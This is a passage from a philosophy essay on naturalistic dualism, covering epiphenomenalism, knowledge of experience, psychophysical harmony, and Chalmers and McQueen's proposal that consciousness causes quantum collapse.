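| Connection | The supporting belief causes it | The experience is part of it |
| Standing of the support | The supporting belief is itself justified | The person is acquainted with the experience |

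Beliefs of this special kind cannot be false, because the feeling the cook points to gives her concept its content. People can still have false beliefs about their experiences. "I'm in pain" applies a concept the cook already had, and people can misapply such concepts. Someone who expects to be burned may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one. Chalmers thinks a short inference justifies everyday beliefs about experience. The cook notices that her feeling is like *that*, recognises that a feeling like *that* is pain, and concludes that she is in pain.

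Chalmers also asks why we cannot form beliefs of this kind about, say, height. If a statue two metres tall looks one metre tall, any concept you form from how it looks will be a concept of one metre. The height affects the concept only through your experience of it. He infers that we have a relation to our experiences that we do not have to anything else.

The proposal answers Shoemaker's argument as it stands, but a critic can restate the argument. The cook and her twin both still judge, in Chalmers's functional sense, that they are in pain, so the critic can ask what reason the cook has to trust her judgment.

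### Memory and reference

Chalmers recalls the tangy smell of mothballs in a closet from his childhood. According to the causal theory of memory, he can remember the smell only if his experience of it helped cause his present state, which an experience with no effects could not do.

Chalmers replies that a causal chain between brain states is enough. His brain state as a child left traces that now lead him to believe that the closet smelled that way. If acquaintance justified his original belief, that justification can carry over to the later one. If someone insists that real memory requires a causal link to the experience itself, he says we can speak of "pseudo-remembering" our experiences without losing anything important.

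This seems right, but it leaves memory much less secure than knowledge of a present experience. Suppose that until last night the psychophysical laws paired Burn with pleasure, and that they have paired it with pain ever since. The cook's brain would contain the same traces as before, so she would now recall yesterday's burn as painful. Chalmers can reply that such a change would be arbitrary and that we have no reason to believe it happened. He accepts that our relation to past experiences is indirect, so he does not claim that we are certain about them.

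A similar objection uses the causal theory of reference, which holds that we can talk or think about a thing only if it has affected us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* describes how a critic can use this theory to argue against the conceivability of zombies. If zombies are conceivable, so is a world whose inhabitants have experiences with no effects. According to the causal theory, these people could not refer to their experiences or know about them. But being conscious arguably involves being able to do both. The critic concludes that such a world is contradictory, so zombies are inconceivable. This argument also threatens interactionists, because they too rely on zombies being conceivable.

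Chalmers denies that reference always needs a causal link. The phrase "the largest star in the universe" refers to a particular star whether or not that star has ever affected us. He says reference requires only a concept that something in the world could satisfy. Our concept of Santa Claus is an example, although nothing satisfies it. Reference usually involves a causal link because we mostly refer to things we know about, and we know about most things through their effects.

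The star example shows that reference does not always need a causal link, but it does not explain how the cook refers to her pain. We pick out the star by a description, whereas Chalmers thinks nobody can define consciousness in more basic terms. He therefore has to appeal again to her direct acquaintance with the pain to explain how she refers to it.

### Does acquaintance help if it leaves no trace?

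Chalmers's zombie twin would say everything Chalmers says about acquaintance. Chalmers answers that this matters only to other people, who cannot tell the two of them apart, and that he knows he is not the zombie because he has experiences.

This is consistent but strange. If the psychophysical laws stopped working while the cook was saying "I'm certain that I'm in pain," she would finish the sentence in the same tone of voice, and her brain would go on to draw the same conclusions. Acquaintance may turn her belief into knowledge, but it doesn't influence what she says about it.

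Chalmers finds some indirect support for his view in how little people can say about what an experience is like. When two people whose colour experiences are inverted relative to each other both report a red experience, they communicate only that it is the kind red things usually cause. This would be unsurprising if the felt quality of the experience had no effect on speech. The argument is stronger for particular colours than for consciousness as a whole, because people say a great deal about consciousness.

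Robert Kirk thinks that experiences without effects could not be part of a person's mental life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument, which includes his example of electrical currents that mirror the brain's activity without affecting it. People attend to their experiences, think about them, remember them and compare them, which Kirk calls being in "epistemic contact" with them. These activities require processing, in which some changes cause others. Experiences without effects cannot do any processing, so the brain must do it all.

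But according to Kirk, the brain's only relations to such experiences are that it causes them and that they share the structure of its activity. It would have the same relations to the currents, and nobody would be in epistemic contact with those. Kirk concludes that the idea of conscious people whose experiences have no effects is contradictory. Like the argument from reference, his reasoning extends to everyone who thinks zombies are conceivable.

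A dualist can reply that Kirk has left out acquaintance. Nobody is acquainted with the currents, but on Chalmers's view a person is acquainted with an experience just by having it, and it is hard to conceive of a pain that nobody is acquainted with. This reasonably accounts for the cook's contact with the pain she has now.

This account is less convincing about comparisons between experiences. Suppose someone judges that today's burn hurts more than yesterday's. Her brain reaches this judgment by comparing today's brain state with the traces of yesterday's. The judgment is correct about the pains only because psychophysical laws pair more intense brain states with more intense pain. A dualist may accept this as enough for knowledge, but the pains play no causal role in the comparison.

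### Jackson's change of mind

Jackson accepted epiphenomenalism because of his argument about Mary, the scientist who sees red for the first time. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* quotes his remark that it is hard to hold the view "without sounding like someone who believes in fairies". Michael Watkins, Fredrik Stjernberg and Neil Campbell each objected that the argument is inconsistent with the view, because Mary is supposed to gain knowledge from her new experience and an experience without effects could not give her any. Jackson called this the most powerful reply to his argument that he knew of. In 1998, after 16 years, he announced that he had changed his mind.

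Jackson gives his reasons in his postscript. Seeing red leaves a memory trace, which sustains our knowledge of what the experience is like after it ends. Even a false memory trace would serve the same purpose, so he thinks it was always a mistake to say that only someone who had seen red could know what seeing it is like. He proposes a rough maxim that we should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. Since he takes interactionism to be false, he thinks Mary's new knowledge has purely physical causes. By the maxim, what she learns cannot go beyond the physical facts.

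Jackson still has to explain why Mary seems to learn something more. He thinks sensory experience gives us information about complicated relations and functions, which we normally acquire only by putting together facts from many sources. Researchers have to collect a great deal of data, for example, to find out that a drug slows the progress of AIDS. Seeing a colour is quick and easy, more like seeing that something is round, so we mistake the information for knowledge of an intrinsic property. Because that property is clearly not physical, it seems to be something extra.

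Jackson develops this explanation in *Mind and Illusion*. On his view, an experience of red represents something as red, as a story can represent a dragon without containing one, and our mistake is to treat the redness as a property of the experience itself. He says he has "capitulated" to the majority of philosophers, who side with science when it conflicts with their intuitions.

Some dualists were not persuaded. *Jackson's apostasy* (2002) argues that Jackson's change of mind rests on a subtly question-begging argument and an inadequate explanation of the intuition about Mary. It also argues that false memory traces make little difference to the original argument. Jackson's later argument seems to beg the question against Chalmers's kind of dualism. His maxim is sensible for things we know about through their effects, such as the contents of newspapers, but the dispute is about whether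 we know about our own experiences that way.

Nagasawa offers another reply, which Jackson had suggested in 1982. Epiphenomenalism denies only that experiences have physical effects, so Mary's experience could still cause her to know what red is like, if that knowledge is not physical either. Nagasawa accepts that the experience would still not cause anything she says about it. The reply also faces a difficulty like the one Kim raised about pain and dread. If Mary's brain state is already enough to give her the knowledge, her experience seems unnecessary as a cause. A dualist who holds that the experience is part of the knowledge avoids this difficulty, because a part does not have to cause the whole.

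## Why experiences fit the behaviour they accompany

Even if the cook knows that her burn hurts, that does not explain why it hurts. People pull away when they feel pain and seek more when they feel pleasure, and those who say they are having a red experience usually are. But if experience has no physical effects, all this behaviour would be the same under other psychophysical laws, such as the pleasure law in the earlier three-law model.

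In 2002 Chalmers conceded that for an epiphenomenalist the match between experiences and reports looks like "something of a lucky coincidence". He thought dualists who accept overdetermination also need laws that happen to produce this match. An epiphenomenalist might answer that these laws are the most natural ones, but Chalmers thought anyone who claims this has a significant burden of proof.

### Two kinds of harmony

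Philosophers call the match psychophysical harmony. Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, divide it into two main kinds. The first is "normative harmony", a term they take from Adam Pautz, in which experiences give people reasons to do what their brains make them do anyway. Pain gives the cook a reason to get away from the pan, and Burn, the brain state that comes with the pain, makes her do so. The same holds for perception. When someone cups her hands to catch a ball, her experience of something round justifies her belief that a round thing is coming. Under different psychophysical laws, she could have experienced a triangle or random static and still caught the ball just as well.

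Semantic harmony is the fact that what people say about their experiences tends to be true. Some of this is easy to explain. If everyone's red and green experiences were swapped, people would probably still be right to say that tomatoes gave them "red" experiences, because the word would refer to whatever experience tomatoes gave them. But people also say that their red experiences are more like their orange ones than their green ones, which would be false if every brain state came with the experience of the same buzzing noise.

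A dualist can point out that Burn causes both the cook's pain and her words, which explains why they go together. Cutter and Crummett reply by imagining two machines that make sounds and print words. One always crunches before it prints "HIGH" and buzzes softly before it prints "LOUD". The other makes a high-pitched noise before "HIGH" and a loud noise before "LOUD". A common cause inside each machine would explain why certain words regularly follow certain sounds, but not why the second machine's words describe its sounds.

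### How unlikely is the match?

A small calculation gives some idea of the luck involved. Suppose there are five kinds of behaviour, each with one kind of experience that fits it:

| Behaviour | Experience that fits |
| --- | --- |
| Pulling away | Pain |
| Seeking more | Pleasure |
| Cupping the hands | Seeing something round |
| Feeling for corners | Seeing something square |
| Saying "That's loud" | Hearing a loud noise |

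If the laws could pair the five behaviours with the five experiences in any order, the first behaviour could go with any of the five experiences, the second with any of the remaining four, and so on. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 pairings, and only one of them gives every behaviour the experience that fits it. In 44 of them no behaviour has the right experience, and in another 45 only one does.

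The figure of one in 120 assumes that the laws pair each experience with exactly one kind of behaviour. If they could pair the same experience with several kinds, there would be 5⁵ = 3,125 possibilities. The figure also depends on how finely we divide up behaviour. With ten kinds instead of five, the chance falls to about one in 3.6 million, and with only pain and pleasure it rises to one in two. In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch considers only pain and pleasure but allows that either might have accompanied neutral things. She concludes that the chance of a mismatch would have been more than a half, and perhaps far more.

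The most doubtful assumption is that all the pairings are equally likely. We have only one universe to observe, so we cannot count how often each set of laws occurs. Scientists also usually give more weight to a simple law than to an arbitrary list, and one general principle might determine all five pairings. The calculation therefore shows only that the match would be surprising if every pairing were equally likely.

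### Two evolutionary objections

It is natural to suppose that evolution explains why burns hurt. Critics of epiphenomenalism have made two different arguments from this idea.

Karl Popper argued that if experience were useless, it could not have evolved. Frank Jackson answered this kind of argument in 1982 with the example of the polar bear's thick coat. The coat's weight doesn't help the bear, but a coat that warm has to be heavy, so bears evolved heavy coats anyway. Experience could likewise be a by-product of useful brain states. Chalmers gives much the same answer, and it is enough to refute Popper's argument.

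William James had made a better argument in 1890. He observed that starvation, suffocation, burns and wounds are unpleasant, while eating, resting and being healthy are pleasant. If feelings have no effects, he asked, why couldn't burning "give thrills of delight" and breathing cause agony? The by-product reply does not answer him, because he was asking why the by-product suits the behaviour so well. The weight of the bear's coat follows from the physics of fur, but on a dualist view nothing about Burn by itself implies that it hurts. A cook who enjoyed her burns but still pulled away from them would survive just as well as one who suffered, so natural selection could not favour either. Chalmers says we can expect more complex experiences to evolve along with more complex brains if the psychophysical laws "have the right form", but this leaves open James's question of why the laws have that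 form.

*Quanta and Qualia* (2016) extends the problem to everything we are conscious of. A person could escape from a tiger while conscious of nothing, or conscious only of some physical quantity in her kneecaps. If experience has no effects and simple laws connect it with matter, it is hard to see why our experience contains so much information relevant to our survival.

James's argument assumes that if pleasure had any effect, it would make animals seek more of whatever caused it. Interactionism alone does not imply this, as William Robinson and Joseph Corabi point out in a criticism that Mørch reports. Under an interactionist's laws, injury could cause pleasure and pleasure could cause withdrawal. Natural selection would then favour creatures that enjoyed being burned. To predict what we actually find, the interactionist has to add that pain in particular causes avoidance, but an epiphenomenalist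 can just as easily add that pain accompanies the brain states that cause avoidance.

Saad (2022), in *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, also thinks it is a mistake to treat harmony as a special problem for epiphenomenalists. Naturalistic dualists need to explain harmony, but they are no worse off than an interactionist who says only that experience has some effects.

### Mørch's argument that experiences have powers

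Mørch accepts this criticism of James but thinks that what she calls the phenomenal powers view escapes it. On this view, pain makes people try to avoid it simply because of how it feels, and no separate law is needed to connect the feeling with its effect.

Mørch imagines Maya, who has never been able to feel pain and does not know that people avoid it. After being cured, Maya steps on a nail. Mørch thinks that Maya could tell from this single experience that the feeling will make anyone who has it try to avoid it, unless they have some other motive. Mørch finds it very hard to conceive that pain could make someone want more of it through its unpleasantness alone, although we can imagine a law of nature that makes people seek pain.

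If pain works this way, natural selection can explain why creatures feel it when they are injured and not when they eat. Creatures that feel pain when injured will try to avoid injury, while any that feel pain when eating will avoid food and starve. Mørch considers this a better explanation than a list of laws because it derives the effects of both pain and pleasure from a single principle. It also leaves less unexplained, since anyone who attends to how pain feels can see why it makes people try to avoid it.

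One could object that Maya's prediction reflects an evolved instinct. Mørch replies that we can conceive of exceptions to our other instinctive expectations, such as the expectation that things do not act on one another at a distance. Another apparent difficulty is pain asymbolia, in which people say they feel pain but do not mind it. Mørch thinks their pain lacks the unpleasant component of ordinary pain, and so feels different.

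A more serious difficulty is explaining why trying to avoid pain would produce movements that help to avoid it. Cutter and Crummett grant that it is hard to conceive of pain making someone try to prolong it, but they find it easy to conceive of pain putting out a candle on the other side of the world, or moving particles in the brain in ways that do not help the person avoid it. Mørch acknowledges that her view may predict only that creatures will try to avoid pain. She suggests that natural selection might favour those whose attempts succeed, or that we could simply assume that attempts usually succeed.

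Natural selection could do this only if the attempts affected the body, so a naturalistic dualist who thinks experience has no physical effects cannot use Mørch's explanation. She suggests combining it with Russellian monism. It also explains less about perception than about pain, since seeing a colour does not seem to push anyone toward a particular action.

Mørch has since used harmony as one of several arguments for the view, in a draft called *Phenomenal Powers*. Wright (2024), in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, also defends James, but argues that the explanation requires the self to have causal powers.

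### Cutter and Crummett's argument for theism

Cutter and Crummett think that harmony is strong evidence for God. They assume dualism and causal closure. A good God would have a reason to choose harmonious laws, because these allow people to act rationally and respond to evidence. If the universe has no purpose, nothing similar favours these laws over the many others that would produce a mismatch.

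They put the argument in terms of Bayes's theorem, which in this case says that

new odds of theism = old odds × P(harmony given theism) / P(harmony given atheism).

Suppose that atheism is ten times as probable as theism before we consider harmony, and that harmony is 50 times as probable given theism as given atheism. Taking harmony into account then makes theism five times as probable as atheism (1/10 × 50 = 5). The numbers are illustrative, although Cutter and Crummett call the figure of 50 very conservative. Harmony can support theism even if it is unlikely given theism, as long as it is much less likely given atheism. Similarly, if the stars spelled out a religious message, that would be evidence for God even though nobody would have expected God to write it.

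A similar argument starts from the physical constants, which seem to lie within the narrow ranges that allow life. Some philosophers respond that there may be many universes with different constants, and that we could only find ourselves in one that allows life. This response does not work well for the harmony between experience and behaviour. Someone whose pleasures and pains were swapped could still observe her universe, so we would not have to find ourselves in a harmonious one.

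Cutter and Crummett allow that harmony may support other hypotheses equally well, such as a universe that tends toward what is valuable without any God. Critics also doubt that theism is probable enough to begin with. Mørch sets theism aside for reasons such as the problem of evil. Pautz finds harmony deeply troubling and has no solution, but he asks why we should not infer a God who loves suffering, or cheese, since the world contains plenty of both. Cutter and Crummett answer that a God who knows what is good would have a reason to promote it, whereas a love of nothing but cheese would be arbitrary. This is a reasonable reply to the cheese example, but the amount of suffering in the world is still evidence against a good God. Cutter and Crummett accept that it may be, but argue that the evidence from harmony could outweigh it.

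### Is harmony so improbable without design?

The argument for theism also needs harmony to be very unlikely on its own. One reply is that simpler laws are more likely and might produce harmony. Cutter and Crummett think the simplest laws would not. They say it would be simpler for every physical state to produce an experience of the same buzzing noise, or for experience to reflect the behaviour of individual particles, which would make experience chaotic.

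Our experience is not a constant buzz, though, so a dualist can ask which simple laws would produce experiences as varied as ours. Under one candidate law, the structure of experience mirrors that of the information the brain uses to control behaviour. This might explain why people who cup their hands see something round, and why their judgments of similarity are true. But it would not obviously explain why burns hurt, because exchanging pain and pleasure throughout might preserve the same structure. Appealing to simplicity therefore seems to help more with perception than with pain and pleasure, the cases that interested James.

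Another reply is that pain's badness may depend on its role. If an experience is bad only because people dislike or avoid it, then it is no coincidence that they avoid bad experiences. On this view, any feeling the laws had attached to Burn would have been bad. *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023), a reply to Cutter and Crummett on the blog Naturalism Next, includes an objection of this kind.

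Cutter and Crummett respond that if pain is bad because its role is to produce a feeling of dislike, we can still ask why that feeling goes with avoidance. If pain is bad because of the behaviour it goes with, then a mind without a body could have exactly the same experience as a torture victim without anything bad happening to it, which is hard to believe. Explaining pain's badness by its role also leaves most of semantic harmony unexplained, because the truth of a judgment that two colours look alike does not depend on whether anything is bad.

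Naturalism Next also objects that the world is less harmonious than Cutter and Crummett suggest. There are exceptions, such as an addict who keeps seeking a drug he no longer enjoys, but the match is still far better than the five-by-five example would lead us to expect from chance.

### Do physicalists have the same problem?

Physicalists may seem able to explain this fit easily. If pain just is a state that makes people avoid things, then it could not have been paired with some other behaviour, and an identity arguably needs no explanation.

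Cutter and Crummett accept that such an identity would explain the match, but they deny that physicalism in general predicts it. According to functionalism, pain is some functional state. Before looking at the evidence, most functionalists have to allow that pain could turn out to be a state that makes people seek more of it. A dualist could equally claim that her theory guarantees the match, because it includes a law connecting pain with avoidance. In both cases, only a specific version of the theory implies the match, and that version was one of many possibilities.

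A physicalist can object that these alternatives were never possible. Mørch cites Corabi's answer that we should choose between explanations by what each theory would lead us to expect. If calling something necessary were enough to explain it, the theory that everything happens necessarily would be an excellent explanation of everything.

This seems to put physicalists who think zombies are conceivable in much the same position as dualists. Analytic functionalists avoid the problem because they think "pain" simply means a state with a certain role. On their view, it would be contradictory for pain to play the role of pleasure, so there is no coincidence to explain. Mørch agrees but thinks most people do not conceive of pain this way.

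### Saad's proposals

According to Saad's summary of his own 2019 paper, a basic law might make experiences tend to cause whatever they give people reason to do or judge. This would explain why experiences fit behaviour, but it gives experience a causal role. Cutter and Crummett point out that a dualist who accepts causal closure could reverse the law, so that each brain state comes with the experience whose reasons best fit what the state makes people do or judge. The brain state produced by a burn would then hurt because it makes people pull away. This is probably the most direct solution available to naturalistic dualists, but it requires a basic law of nature that refers to reasons, which no known law of physics does.

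By 2022 Saad had doubts about such laws, because we can still ask why they hold when so many others would not have produced harmony. He argued that panpsychism makes harmony less puzzling. If nearly everything physical is conscious, most kinds of experience probably don't fit what follows them, and the few that do are no more surprising than winning tickets in a large lottery. He doubted that a designer is a better explanation if only living things are conscious, because harmony would then be surprisingly rare for a universe designed to produce it.

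The obvious objection is that countless mismatched minds elsewhere would not seem to make human pain more likely to fit human behaviour, just as selling more lottery tickets does not make any particular person more likely to win. Saad discusses an objection of this kind and thinks it is mistaken, but the objection makes panpsychism look less like an explanation of our own case.

In *A dualist theory of experience* (2025), Saad proposes "delegatory dualism", on which each kind of experience has its own causal profile, meaning the effects it tends to produce. Under one basic law, a physical state comes with an experience whose profile matches its own. Under another, the experience causes the effects in place of the physical state. In his simplified example, pain tends to cause wincing, so a brain state that would cause wincing comes with pain, and the pain then causes the wince. This violates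 causal closure, but no experiment could detect the violation because the person winces exactly as physics predicts.

The theory explains why experiences and brain states have matching effects, but not why each experience has the effects it does. If pleasure were the experience that tended to cause wincing, the same laws would make injuries pleasant. To rule this out, Saad would need to add something like Mørch's claim that pain has its effects because of how it feels. An epiphenomenalist could not adopt the theory, because on her view experiences have no physical effects for the laws to match.

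In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid raises the prior question of why the psychophysical laws apply to anything in the universe at all. A law that linked pain only to a physical state that never occurs would produce no pain. Schmid argues that some of the solutions to the problem of psychophysical harmony face new difficulties when extended to this one.

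## Views that give non-physical consciousness a causal role

Many of the problems for naturalistic dualism come from the idea that conscious experience has no effect on the brain. Interactionists and Russellian monists both reject this idea. Interactionists deny causal closure, while Russellian monists keep it and treat experience, or its ingredients, as the inner nature of physical causes. Chalmers takes both views seriously.

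### Superposition and collapse

The interactionist proposal that Chalmers has developed furthest relies on quantum mechanics. In that theory, an electron can be in a superposition of two places, A and B. Physicists write its state as

ψ = a|A⟩ + b|B⟩,

where a and b are numbers called amplitudes. On the standard account, this is not just a way of saying that nobody knows where the electron is. The two parts of a superposition can interfere with each other, as overlapping waves do, and experiments can detect the interference. But anyone who measures the electron's position finds it in one place. By the Born rule, the probability of finding it at A is |a|², and the probability of finding it at B is |b|².

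The textbook theory has two rules for how this state, the wave function, changes. Usually the wave function follows the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic and tends to spread superpositions. For example, if an electron in a superposition interacts with a detector, the detector enters a superposition too. But when someone makes a measurement, the wave function collapses at random into one of the possible outcomes.

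Standard quantum mechanics does not define what counts as a measurement. A detector consists of particles, so it is unclear why it should ever cause a collapse instead of following the Schrödinger equation. Physicists have proposed several solutions. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, collapses never happen and every outcome occurs. In David Bohm's interpretation, particles have definite positions all along. In other theories, collapses happen spontaneously. The physicist Eugene Wigner suggested in 1961 that a conscious observer causes the collapse.

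Few physicists accept Wigner's idea. In 1997, Chalmers found it odd that philosophers reject interactionism because they think it conflicts with physics, while physicists reject Wigner's interpretation because it is dualist. Someone who already has good reasons to be a dualist can ignore the physicists' objection, but that gives no positive reason to accept Wigner's idea, and the rival interpretations don't require consciousness.

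### Consciousness as the trigger

In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021), Chalmers and McQueen try to turn Wigner's suggestion into a precise theory. They propose that consciousness is "superposition-resistant", meaning that superpositions of different experiences are impossible or unstable.

Suppose an electron is in a superposition of being at A and being at B, and a woman looks at a detector that shows its position. The superposition spreads to the detector, then to her eyes and early visual cortex, and finally to the brain states that go with experience. If only the Schrödinger equation applied, she would be in a superposition of seeing "A" and seeing "B". Wigner thought this absurd, because it would leave her in a kind of "suspended animation". If consciousness resists superposition, her experience collapses into seeing "A" or seeing "B". Her brain, the detector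 and the electron collapse with it, because the superposition has linked their states.

In the dualist version of the theory, the brain and consciousness affect each other. A psychophysical law gives a person the experiences that correspond to her brain state, a further law makes those experiences collapse, and her brain state changes to match. A materialist could also accept the theory, by saying that consciousness is a complex physical property and that a law of physics makes this property trigger collapses.

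The philosopher of physics David Albert had earlier objected that "conscious" is too vague a word for a law of nature. Chalmers and McQueen answer that researchers now have at least one mathematical theory of when a system is conscious. Different theories of this kind would also predict collapses in different places, and experiments could in principle detect the difference.

### The Zeno problem

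The simplest version of the proposal forbids superpositions of experience altogether. Unfortunately, this would prevent anyone's experience from ever changing.

A small example shows why. Suppose that a sleeper's brain, if nothing interfered, would pass from unconsciousness (U) to consciousness (C) in one second, and that its state after t seconds would be

ψ(t) = cos(πt/2)|U⟩ + sin(πt/2)|C⟩.

Now suppose that something makes the state collapse n times during that second, at equal intervals. Each time, the chance that it collapses back to U is cos²(π/2n). The chance that she is still asleep after all n collapses is this number multiplied by itself n times:

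| Collapses in one second | Chance that she never wakes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 98% |

With more collapses, the chance that she stays asleep approaches 100%. A law that forbids superpositions of consciousness has the same effect as collapsing the state continuously, so she would never wake up. Physicists call this the quantum Zeno effect, after the Greek philosopher who argued that motion is impossible. The same effect would have prevented consciousness from ever appearing in the universe.

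Chalmers and McQueen consider the problem fatal to the simple version. *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018), by Okon and Sebastián, also lists it among the difficulties for theories of this type.

### Gradual collapse

Chalmers and McQueen avoid the Zeno problem by allowing superpositions of experience but making them unstable. They borrow the mechanism from the physicist Philip Pearle, in whose theory superpositions of mass in different places collapse gradually.

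Pearle compares the collapse of a superposition to a game between two gamblers who start with $60 and $40 and bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one of them has everything. Because the game is fair, the first gambler's expected holding stays at $60. He must finish with either $100 or nothing, so his chance of winning is 60%. In the same way, the squared amplitudes fluctuate until one of them reaches 1 and the others 0. An outcome that starts with a squared amplitude of 0.6 occurs 60% of the time, as the Born rule requires.

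The general equation for a collapse of this sort, in suitable units, is

dψ = [−iH dt + √λ (A − ⟨A⟩) dW − ½λ (A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ.

The term with H is the ordinary Schrödinger equation. A represents the quantity that resists superposition, ⟨A⟩ is its average value in the current state, W is random noise, and λ sets the speed of collapse. If the system already has a definite value of A, the difference A − ⟨A⟩ contributes nothing and only the Schrödinger equation remains. The more widely the superposed values differ, the faster the collapse.

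Applying this equation to consciousness requires a physical quantity in place of A. Chalmers and McQueen take theirs from integrated information theory, without endorsing that theory. Its best-known measure, Φ, is roughly the extent to which the causal powers of a whole system go beyond those of its parts. Okon and Sebastián propose that Φ itself resists superposition. Chalmers and McQueen object that Φ measures only how conscious a system is. Someone in a dark room looking at a screen in a superposition of green and blue might have the same Φ whichever colour she saw, so nothing would make her experience collapse to one colour.

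They therefore use what the theory calls a Q-shape, a mathematical object meant to capture the whole structure of an experience. Even a network of two units that swap their states has one. Φ is 1 both when only one unit is on and when both are off, but the two states have different Q-shapes. A superposition of them would therefore be unstable, and how fast it collapsed would depend on how far apart the Q-shapes are.

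This solves the Zeno problem if λ has a suitable value, neither so large that experience freezes nor so small that measurements have no definite results. It also allows consciousness to emerge. An unconscious universe would develop small superpositions of consciousness and unconsciousness. Most of these would collapse back to unconsciousness, but eventually one would collapse to consciousness.

The repair implies that people would often be in superpositions of different experiences. A person in a superposition of seeing something at A and seeing it at B would not say that she saw it in both places, as someone with double vision might. Chalmers and McQueen suggest that there might be something it is like to be in such a state, although nobody could notice or report it. They admit that this is a significant drawback. Allowing superposed experiences also weakens the original reason for bringing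 in consciousness, since Wigner argued that such experiences are absurd.

### Testing the model

If a property resists superposition, experimenters who put a system in a superposition of that property should find less interference than the Schrödinger equation predicts. By 2019, physicists had detected interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms. If consciousness quickly collapses wave functions, it is therefore unlikely to be present in every particle.

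Quantum computers offer a more specific test, because integrated information theory implies that even very simple networks are slightly conscious. In 2016, researchers built a quantum gate in which a control bit determines whether two other bits swap places. By putting the control bit in a superposition, they put the gate in a superposition of swapping and not swapping. Chalmers and McQueen don't think this refutes their model, because the two bits don't influence each other in both directions and so probably have no integrated information (Φ). But a similar device with feedback could refute it, and they expect someone to build one. They call it "foolhardy" to bet against superpositions of larger and larger systems.

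A defender could then say that only systems with a Φ above some threshold are conscious, say that collapses happen slowly, or choose another theory of consciousness. These are reasonable responses to a first failure, but the theory predicts less each time a defender uses one.

The most direct test would be to isolate a person completely, put her in a superposition of two experiences, and look for interference. Interference would show that consciousness had not caused a collapse. If there was none, and no outside influence had destroyed it, that would suggest that something about people causes collapses. Nobody knows how to do this, and perhaps nobody ever will. Simulating a brain on a quantum computer might be easier, but finding no collapse there would leave open whether biology matters.

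Even the ideal result would not establish interactionism. If experience always matches some brain state, no experiment could distinguish a collapse caused by the experience from one caused by the brain state. Chalmers and McQueen prefer to say that the experience causes it, because this puts a fundamental property in a fundamental law and gives consciousness a role, but these are reasons only for someone who already believes that consciousness is fundamental.

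### Is random collapse enough?

Just after the cook touches the pan, her brain might be in a superposition, with a 70% chance of ending in a quick withdrawal and a 30% chance of ending in a slow one. When her experience collapses, her brain collapses with it, and she withdraws her hand either quickly or slowly. In 1996, Chalmers had worried that a collapse in the objects people observe would not help consciousness affect behaviour. The 2021 model answers this worry because collapses also affect the brain states that lead to action, including those that accompany the experience of choosing to raise one's left hand rather than one's right.

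But the chances would still be 70% and 30% if some unconscious property of her brain triggered the collapse instead. Over thousands of burns, her pain would not make her withdraw quickly or say "That hurts" any more often. Critics call this a dice-rolling role. Chalmers and McQueen agree with most of the criticism, but reply that consciousness would still be the actual cause of the behaviour and might explain why people do anything definite at all.

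On this model, experience would have a real causal role because it makes one of the possible actions happen, but the brain's physical organisation determines how likely each action is. People usually suppose instead that pain makes withdrawal more likely because it is unpleasant. The model therefore does not help explain why experiences fit the behaviour they accompany.

An interactionist could give consciousness a larger causal role by letting it change the probabilities of collapse outcomes. Chalmers and McQueen mention that collapses caused by the experience of acting might favour intelligent choices. They find this unattractive because it complicates a very simple rule, but they think present evidence allows it. The neuroscientist John Eccles had made a similar proposal in 1986. Chalmers replied that one could test it by simulating a brain in which the events consciousness supposedly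 influences were truly random. If Eccles was right, the simulation should behave less sensibly than a person, which Chalmers thought very unlikely.

### The subtraction argument

In 1996, Chalmers raised a more general objection to interactionism that would apply even if the physical world were not causally closed. Eccles held that mental units called psychons act on the brain. Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that psychons exist, affect neurons and are the seat of experience. We could still describe how they affect neurons and one another without mentioning experience. We could also imagine psychons that have all the same effects but no feelings, so the felt character of psychons seems to contribute nothing to the explanation.

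In terms of the earlier model, an interactionist says that

Q(t) = g(P(t)) and P(t+1) = F(P(t), Q(t)),

where P is the state of the cook's brain and Q is her experience. There are two ways to subtract the experience:

- **Replace it:** let some unfelt state X take the place of Q, with the same causes and effects.
- **Bypass it:** combine the two laws into P(t+1) = F(P(t), g(P(t))), so that the brain state has its later effects directly.

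Chalmers used the second method in 1997 against the physicist Henry Stapp, who holds that conscious observation causes quantum wave functions to collapse. In the world of a "quantum zombie", brain states cause the same collapses with no experience in between. He concluded that the problem of epiphenomenalism comes from "the causal closure of the world", meaning that any complete causal account, physical or not, can leave out what the causes feel like.

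The argument shows that one could predict and describe behaviour without mentioning experience. It is much weaker support for the claim that experience would do nothing, because we can leave the intrinsic nature of almost any cause out of a causal account. A physicist can describe what mass does and imagine another property that does exactly the same, but we don't conclude that mass has no effects.

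The argument also obscures a difference between interactionism and epiphenomenalism. Under epiphenomenalism, the cook's pain has no effects, so we can remove it without changing the laws that govern her brain. Under interactionism, the pain helps to move her hand, so if we remove it, her hand will no longer move as it did unless we add another cause or change the laws. The quantum zombie's world, for instance, needs a law by which brain states trigger collapses directly.

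Chalmers accepted a reply of this kind within a year of publishing the argument. An interactionist can say that psychons are wholly experiential. Without the experience, a psychon would be only an "empty place-marker" in a causal network, and the network needs something to do the causing.

The explanation might also be worse without experience. If Mørch is right that pain makes people avoid it because of how it feels, then the feeling makes the avoidance intelligible. An unfelt substitute could have the same effect, but only because of a separate law. The subtraction argument works only if nothing about how pain feels helps to explain what it does, and interactionists need not accept that.

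### Russellian monism

Chalmers's main point in 1997 was that the interactionist's reply also works for people who accept causal closure. If psychons can be wholly experiential, so can the things physicists describe.

This idea comes from Bertrand Russell, who observed in the 1920s that physics describes things by their relations to other things. To have charge, for example, is to affect and respond to other charged things. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how a piece moves, but not whether it is wood or ivory. Chalmers found it hard to believe that the world could consist only of relations, with nothing to be related. He also thought that experience is the only intrinsic property we know directly. Perhaps, then, the intrinsic nature of physical things is experience, or something that gives rise to experience.

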